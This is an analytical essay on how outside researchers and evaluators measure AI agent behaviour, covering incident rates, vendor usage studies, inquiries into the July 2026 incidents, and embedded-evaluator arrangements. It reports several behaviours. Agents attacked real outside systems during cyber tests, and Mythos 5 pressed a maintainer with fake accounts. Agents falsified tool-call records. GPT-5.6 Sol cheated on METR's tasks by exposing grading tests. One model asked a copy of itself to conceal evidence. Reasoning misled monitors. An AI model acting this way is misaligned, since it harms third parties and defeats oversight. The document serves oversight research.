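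Someone who runs the whole test knows both the number of incidents and the total number of runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the test. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Mythos 5 was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The real uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats the runs as independent, but some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The rate applies only to a hard task with open internet access and the vendors' cybersecurity filters off.

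Full logs don't make the choice of denominator obvious. In a September assessment, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's search figures produce very different rates:

| Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs, from the first three incidents | About 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
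| 7 runs, from all four incidents | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 | Runs of a simulated test with no permitted solution | About 80% |

The 481 million transcripts included training runs, subagent logs and tests unrelated to hacking, so most of them probably gave the model little opportunity or reason to attack anyone. Quoting one in 69 million as the risk would be badly misleading. To estimate how readily a model attacks others when it can, a researcher would count only the runs with an open connection and a task that pushed the model to look outside, and would need the transcripts to identify them.

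The incident count can be wrong too. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, which was in a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed these transcripts only while assembling records for METR.

### What vendors publish about ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed published account of agents in ordinary use. It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which covers thousands of customers, and on whole sessions from Claude Code, where Anthropic can link one request to the next. Claude classified the data, for example by rating each API tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy.

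In Claude Code, the median turn (the time the agent works before it stops) lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

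On the API, 80% of tool calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. These figures are reassuring about individual tool calls, but most people worry about whole tasks. Suppose every session had 100 tool calls. The irreversible ones could then affect anywhere from 0.8% of sessions, if they made up every call in those sessions, to 80%, if no session had more than one. Anthropic can't narrow this range either, because it has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions.

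Anthropic acknowledges other weaknesses in the study. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place. To protect privacy, the system also drops any group of actions that too few customers perform, which could remove the rare and dangerous uses that a safety researcher would look for.

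Anthropic published its classification prompts, so an outsider can reuse the method, but she can't reproduce the results. With 10,000 donated turns, she would have only about ten beyond the 99.9th percentile, and those would come from people who chose to donate. She also can't update the figures, and the approval rates may now be very different because the study predates the wider switch to Auto mode.

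A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Both studies are large enough that chance is a minor concern, but the company selects the questions, runs the classifier and decides what to publish. I don't expect it to invent figures, and the first study includes several findings that weaken its conclusions. The greater risk is that nobody outside the company can notice an honest mistake, such as when Anthropic's first search for incidents missed some transcripts.

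### Two inquiries into the summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on records that OpenAI supplied. UK AISI, by contrast, had run its own test, so it already had the records of what the agents did.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. At first they received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would mainly find agents that took part, so the investigators couldn't use the sample to estimate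 what share of all agents did.

After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts (some already in the first set) from agents that had used an unauthorized message board. To check for missing agents, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good way to check whether a company's records are complete, but it worked only because METR had a second set of records to compare them with.

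METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 were at most a few percent of the total. The 90% figure is a better measure of what agents did once they had found the others, while the lower figure is a better measure of how common the behavior was across the whole experiment.

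Agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection. METR found only small, obvious trials of this, but could not rule out subtler cases. The collection was also far too large to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

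About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model that OpenAI had shut down, so METR could not query it. METR could read the reasons those agents gave, but it couldn't test those reasons by running the model again under different conditions. Its agreement also did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

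UK AISI could investigate causes in more depth. In its most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The model had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have taken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the code, condensed the conversation into a summary, and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate copies of the conversation, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

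After about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction clearly prevented most of the attacks, while the evidence about the maintainer had almost no effect on them. Nobody could have learned this from the original transcript, even a complete one.

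The replays are also limited because a model may notice the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognized the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they think this may be partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested. A low attack rate in a replay is therefore weaker evidence about real behavior than a high one.

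UK AISI also depended on the vendors for some things. They let it switch off their cybersecurity filters for the test, and it had access to the models' full reasoning, which ordinary customers don't get. The institute could not determine whether Mythos 5's training caused the gap between the model's answers and its actions without detailed information about that training. It also could not say how likely such behavior is outside testing without the vendors' records of ordinary use.

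### What the hidden reasoning would and would not prove

The full reasoning matters because the same action can follow from different mistakes. In the replays, Mythos 5 often inferred from a file of Claude Code instructions in the project that the maintainer must be an AI agent. The inference was invalid because a human programmer who uses Claude Code would have the same file. A summary might keep the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated but omit the invalid step that led to it. A researcher who saw only the actions would not know that the model had considered the question.

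The reasoning also shows what a model failed to consider. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An outsider with only a customer's view of the product could not have counted these runs. Readers of METR's report also see less of the reasoning than METR did. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let METR quote at most thirty excerpts verbatim, and METR had to paraphrase others.

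A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of why it acts. In July, Anthropic attributed its first three incidents to Claude's apparent belief that its targets were part of a simulation, which Claude had repeatedly stated in its reasoning. In September the company withdrew the explanation. When it edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but mostly behaved as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a belief in the simulation had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have changed the model's behavior more.

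In another of Anthropic's cases, an internal research model wrote that its surroundings were real after all and immediately ended its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most runs, so its restraint the first time may have been luck. Someone who had read only the original trace would have concluded that the model stopped because it realized its surroundings were real.

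Misleading reasoning can also cause monitors to miss bad behavior. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning made it appear that nothing real was at stake. A researcher given the full traces could be misled in the same way. She would do better to treat each stated reason as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the model with the relevant fact changed, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. This requires access to the model as well as the trace, and a vendor may retire the model or, as OpenAI did, shut it down.

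### Privacy and the alternatives to open logs

Privacy is a strong reason not to publish users' sessions. A coding transcript can contain an employer's source code, customers' records and passwords, and many of the people it concerns never agreed to share it. Automatic redaction removes only part of this. When a Claude Code user agrees to share a session after a survey, the program removes keys and tokens that match known patterns but uploads source code and file contents unchanged. Anthropic's own researchers could not manually inspect the data behind their autonomy study, so giving outsiders freer access would be odd.

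However, many of the disputed questions don't require anyone's transcript. A vendor could publish the number of sessions for each version, model and permission mode, and the number in which a safeguard blocked an action. These counts would give researchers a denominator for calculating rates while revealing almost nothing about individual users.

Totals alone are much less reliable for rare harms. Suppose one session in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches every harmful one but wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions. In 100 million sessions it would flag 1,000 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so 99% of the reported cases would be false alarms. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged sessions to find this out.

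Researchers could get that sample with users' consent. Claude Code already asks some users for permission to upload a session, though only to Anthropic, and a similar request could ask to share it with independent researchers. If the vendor chose whom to ask at random, people with complaints would no longer dominate the collection. Users who agreed might still differ from those who refused, but researchers could correct some of that bias if the vendor reported how the two groups compare on session length, version and settings.

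Organizations could also do part of this without the vendor. A university that exports logs from every staff member's coding agent has a complete count of its sessions, including the uneventful ones, and could investigate failures with the consent of the people involved. Its staff would not be typical users. A few thousand sessions would be enough to detect a failure that occurs once in 200 sessions, but one that occurs once in two million would probably never appear.

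## What do researcher and tester programmes provide?

Vendors give some outsiders more access than ordinary customers get. University researchers can apply for free use, and security teams can apply for models that refuse fewer requests. A few specialist organizations test models before release, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. The vendor chooses the participants in each programme below, and no programme is known to give participants logs of customers' sessions.

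| Programme | Who takes part | What they receive | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Researchers at institutions, nonprofits | Up to $1,000 of API credit | The researcher, within the ordinary terms |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Academics, at first from a limited number of universities | Free ChatGPT accounts | The researcher, within the ordinary terms |
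| OpenAI's Daybreak | Approved companies and security specialists | Fewer refusals, a Codex plugin and, for some, a specialized security model | OpenAI's usage policies apply |
| OpenAI's testing before release | Specialist organizations | Early models, some with fewer safeguards or full reasoning, advice on using Codex, and pay | OpenAI reviews and approves the text |
| Anthropic's testing before release and risk-report reviews | METR, Apollo, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI | Early models; for METR, also unredacted risk reports and answers to questions | METR publishes its own reviews; Anthropic's system cards summarize other tests |
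| Google's part in METR's 2026 pilot | METR | Internal models with full reasoning, non-public information | METR, but Google approved the release of its non-public information |

### Credits and free accounts

OpenAI's research credits pay for few agent runs. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, successful applicants must spend the credits within 12 months on publicly available models. OpenAI particularly wants to support people with little money or institutional backing. At the prices Li and colleagues paid for GPT-6 Astra, $1,000 would buy between 50 and 215 runs on Terminal-Bench 4, far too few to compare several harnesses. The same amount would buy many more of Chauvin and colleagues' cheap checks for unannounced model changes.

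A much larger OpenAI programme supports research done with AI rather than research on AI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reported that ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, part of a $250 million initiative, opened in July 2026 with 10,000 places. OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers* lists uses such as testing hypotheses and preparing grant applications. A participant who wanted to study ChatGPT itself would probably see no more of it than a paying customer does.

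In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a review supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) found credit schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic but listed none at Google. Anthropic had also donated credits to a US government research pilot, but not for research on model safety. Harrington and Vermeulen mainly complained that companies acted as gatekeepers and could favor research that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less. They also found that developers shared nothing about how people used their models, and that UK AISI struggled to test new models before release.

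Some of this has improved. Anthropic now publishes usage studies, UK AISI has tested several leading models before launch, and a few testers can read the models' full reasoning. But the companies still decide who gets access.

### Models with fewer safeguards

In August 2026 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems, many of whom had found that leading models often refused their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers: Blue, which provides GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity guardrails, and Red, which provides a specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI, however, says its usage policies and other safeguards still apply. Red is open only to "trusted customer partners", according to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*.

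OpenAI intends Daybreak for defensive work on systems the user owns or has permission to test. A hospital's security team could use Blue to search its own software for flaws. A researcher who wants to measure how often Codex ignores its users' instructions might not qualify, because that is a different kind of work.

Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. A commenter on the essay *Model access for third-parties* (2026) mentioned it but didn't recall any equivalent for the limits that Claude Fable 5 places on AI research.

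### Contracts for testing before release

OpenAI has given outside testers early access to its models since GPT-4. It offers all of them payment or free use of the models, and neither ever depends on the findings, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

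Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving them. One contract excerpt that OpenAI has published treats everything a tester learns from a "non-public model" as confidential. The definition includes any version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date. Testers often work on an early snapshot, or on a version without safeguards, that is never released. Read literally, the clause keeps those results confidential even after the finished model launches, unless OpenAI agrees to publication. Another, more generous excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets, and lets researchers publish noncommercial findings about the public version without approval.

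Anthropic has let METR check its reasoning as well as its models. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR later reviewed how far AI might speed up Anthropic's own research, and for this it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can find weak arguments that no benchmark would reveal, but still depends on Anthropic for much of the evidence.

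Testers often have very little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed, using Claude for the research and spot-checking the results. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, apparently the longest documented period for a recent model. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop.

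Since May 2026 OpenAI has also tried to influence which harness testers use. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks anyone measuring what OpenAI's models can do to run at least a baseline in Codex, and OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the best performance. It has good reason to, since GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests when the harness compacted long conversations. The playbook also cites a UK AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. A tester with early access but a small token budget could therefore still badly underestimate a model.

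### Three METR exercises

METR's work with the companies shows how much access can vary, and how little it sometimes helps.

| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR received | An early model, its reasoning traces, OpenAI's assurances | Four companies' best internal models with full reasoning, plus non-public information | The final model, a "railfree" version with fewer safeguards, full reasoning, a Codex setup guide |
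| Who approved the text | OpenAI | Nobody outside METR, but companies approved the release of non-public information | OpenAI |
| Main result | Time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments | No robust estimate of ability |

METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of automating AI research or of surviving on its own outside human control. This conclusion rested partly on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. For example, OpenAI said that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically. METR also tested the model in the Codex harness and got a time horizon of less than an hour. The tasks weren't exactly the same, but the result gives no reason to think that METR's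 own harness had limited the model's performance.

In its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that any company could have left silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't know whether another company joined and then withdrew. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, a series of such reports will make the industry look safer than it is.

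METR also let companies redact their information and disclosed the redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected such decisions. Financial pressure is less likely, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, but companies can still refuse to take part next time.

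METR (2026) had much deeper access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but couldn't produce a reliable capability estimate because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR finds the time horizon by fitting a curve to results on tasks of different lengths, so if a model cheats on many of the longest tasks, the estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts. The problem has grown quickly:

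| Model | Time horizon after correcting for cheating | Time horizon if cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | About 6 hours | About 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | Over 270 hours |

The choice of scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this may be too harsh, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, but it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

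More access would therefore not have solved METR's measurement problem, because nothing else from OpenAI would have shown whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly. Tasks that are harder to cheat on would help, and different instructions might too, since METR thinks prompt wording affects how often models cheat. Without a measurement of its own, METR relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

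Access mattered more for questions about the model's intentions. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such obvious problems, because this suggests OpenAI would also catch worse ones. But if a later model misbehaves less, it may only have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that an ordinary pre-release test can't show whether this has happened, and that testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

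Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, described in OpenAI's playbook, also shows why testers need to see the model's reasoning. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead to restrictions on it, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. Someone who saw only the answers would have been too confident that the model behaves this way outside tests.

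### What OpenAI changed after the July incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI models reached real systems on the internet during two outside organizations' cybersecurity tests. OpenAI (2026) described both cases on August 4. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on in its test so that agents could find tools as a real attacker would. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, though there is no evidence that anyone connected to it. The security company Irregular had told the models in its test that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

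OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky evaluations and handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. The review would also consider what to expect of testers on isolation, monitoring, handling credentials and when to stop a test, but OpenAI did not announce new rules for them. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) introduced stricter isolation and monitoring, but only for the company's own research systems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

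No tester appears to have reported publicly that it lost access. Irregular paused its own evaluations and UK AISI stopped the related ones, but both chose to do so. By November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced that METR, Apollo and two other organizations would work inside the company, so OpenAI was still cooperating with at least those four. The lack of complaints is only weak evidence that other testers kept their access, because a confidentiality agreement could make them reluctant to complain.

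A strict isolation rule would have prevented Irregular's accident while barely limiting its research. It would have limited UK AISI's research more, because UK AISI wanted to know what agents do with an open internet connection. Requiring clear limits on internet use and close monitoring would suit such tests better than banning the connection. UK AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and it considers this a possible cause of what happened.

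### Is the gap between insiders and outsiders growing?

*Model access for third-parties* argues that company staff will increasingly work with better models than outside safety researchers can get. The essay gives five possible causes, starting with the most serious. Companies may never release their best models, or may release them months after staff start using them. They may also add safeguards that don't apply to staff, charge more than outsiders can afford, or keep methods such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) to themselves.

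The argument about delay is partly mathematical. Let u(T) be how many times faster the best model makes research at time T, and suppose that outsiders must use the model from a period δ earlier. The insiders' advantage is then

advantage = u(T) / u(T − δ)

If u grows by a constant percentage each year, the advantage stays the same. If that percentage rises, the same delay puts outsiders further behind each year. Using a forecast from the AI Futures Project, the essay estimates that in June 2028 the best model would make software research 2.8 times faster, while a model three months older would make it about twice as fast. By February 2029 the figures would be 84 and 9, so the advantage, which is the ratio between them, would have risen from 1.4 to about 9. These figures depend entirely on a forecast of extremely rapid progress. According to the essay, they probably also overstate the gap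 for outsiders, whose work is often less like software research.

Events in 2026 support part of the argument. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected partners, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI was delaying Astra after tests found critical hacking abilities. But Astra later reached customers, which let Li and colleagues test it in Codex. So far, outsiders have faced delays and added safeguards more often than permanent exclusion.

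The essay predicted that safeguards would matter little, but several researchers disagreed in the comments. One wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had been a "huge issue" for work on keeping AI systems under control. Another reported that Apollo had no access to a version of Fable 5 without restrictions on AI research, and a METR employee wrote that working under those restrictions all the time would seriously hamper METR's measurements. These comments date from the summer. The arrangements may have changed since, but this is hard to check because METR treats non-public access as confidential.

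The security case for selective access is strong when a model is unreleased or lacks safeguards, because everyone who can use it is another target for thieves. On August 31, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and later probed its systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A key to a model without cybersecurity safeguards could have given them a powerful hacking tool. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codenames. Many university groups would struggle to match these precautions.

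A commenter on the essay replies that the added risk would be small if far fewer outsiders than employees had access, for example one outsider for every five employees. This is reasonable if the outsiders protect their access about as well as employees do, which a vendor can require. But security doesn't justify choosing testers for their friendliness or controlling their conclusions, and it is a poor reason to restrict credits for models that anyone can already buy.

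### Which programmes cover the product?

Most of these programmes give access to a model, and few test the product that customers use. API credits pay for use of a model in whatever harness the researcher chooses. The free ChatGPT accounts include the real product, but OpenAI provides them for other kinds of research. Daybreak users can work in Codex, but they get fewer refusals than ordinary customers. The Frontier Risk Report covered agents inside the companies, where the tools and monitoring may be very different from those in the customer product.

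OpenAI's request for a Codex baseline brings the native harness into tests before release. This is an improvement, but the tested model may still be an early version or lack its usual safeguards. OpenAI also asks for the baseline only in tests of what a model can do, and the playbook does not specify how testers should study a model's tendency to misbehave.

UK AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 came closer to a test of the whole product. OpenAI says the two teams met roughly weekly from May until the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with special configurations to make testing easier. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to fix how it enforced its policies or to retrain its safety classifiers. An API test of the model alone would have missed faults in the parts of the product outside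 the model.

A test before release can't cover what the vendor changes afterward. UK AISI tested Opus 4.6 before its launch on February 5, 2026, so it could not have found the Claude Code faults that Anthropic introduced in March.

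## Do evaluators inside the companies close the gap?

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems and staff. She could still be there when the company changes the product after launch, unlike a tester who gets access to a model for a few weeks beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI both took on embedded evaluators in 2026. Most of the announced work concerns how the companies train models and use them internally, and none of the agreements focuses mainly on customers' agents.

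### What the companies promised

The promises came in September 2026, after details emerged of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea in public posts.

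Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, the accord commits companies to much less than Altman promised, since a company could partner with an auditor who never sees an internal system. The difference became important in November, when OpenAI presented its new agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of September 12, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

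Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Models can also notice that they are being tested. Many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. Apollo had the companies' internal agents in mind, but this last point applies equally to a coding agent on a customer's laptop.

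Anthropic's reason for embedding evaluators is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and give the public their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because an embedded evaluator has only the authority the company agreed to, not a regulator's.

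### METR at Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. The fullest account of the terms from outside the company is a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

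METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

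These terms are new. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the METR reviewers did not change their conclusions. But the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, so there was little secret material to redact.

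METR's first large assessment from inside Anthropic is a better test because the evaluators saw far more. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR again took no payment, and it used its free tokens mostly to analyze data.

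METR concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

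Readers can examine those figures, but not most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted that evidence, although METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

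For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in its October announcement. The work began two months before that announcement, so it may have run under older terms. METR's next assessment should show whether the narrower rule applies in practice.

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If it has found methods that make AI research much faster, publishing them could help rivals build dangerous models sooner. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. A second group of experts might well reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, but the redactions prevent them from examining it.

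### Accenture and SecureBio

Anthropic named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. SecureBio specializes in biological risks, and OpenAI used its test of virology knowledge on GPT-5. Accenture is a consulting company whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Accenture's tasks as evaluating models and probing them for weaknesses, assessing their alignment, and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

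Unlike most evaluators, Accenture knows how businesses use AI, which is relevant to customers' agents. But it is less clearly independent than METR. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it might lose work if it published a report that put companies off using Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI systems, says an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on what other work it does with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

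### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on November 16, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised each group access based on what its assessment needs, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

Apollo has the broadest assignment. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. If all six work full time, the project will take about 100 person-weeks,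 compared with about 27 for METR's assessment at Anthropic.

METR has a narrower assignment but more freedom within it. It will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. It will look especially for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The two organizations have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors.

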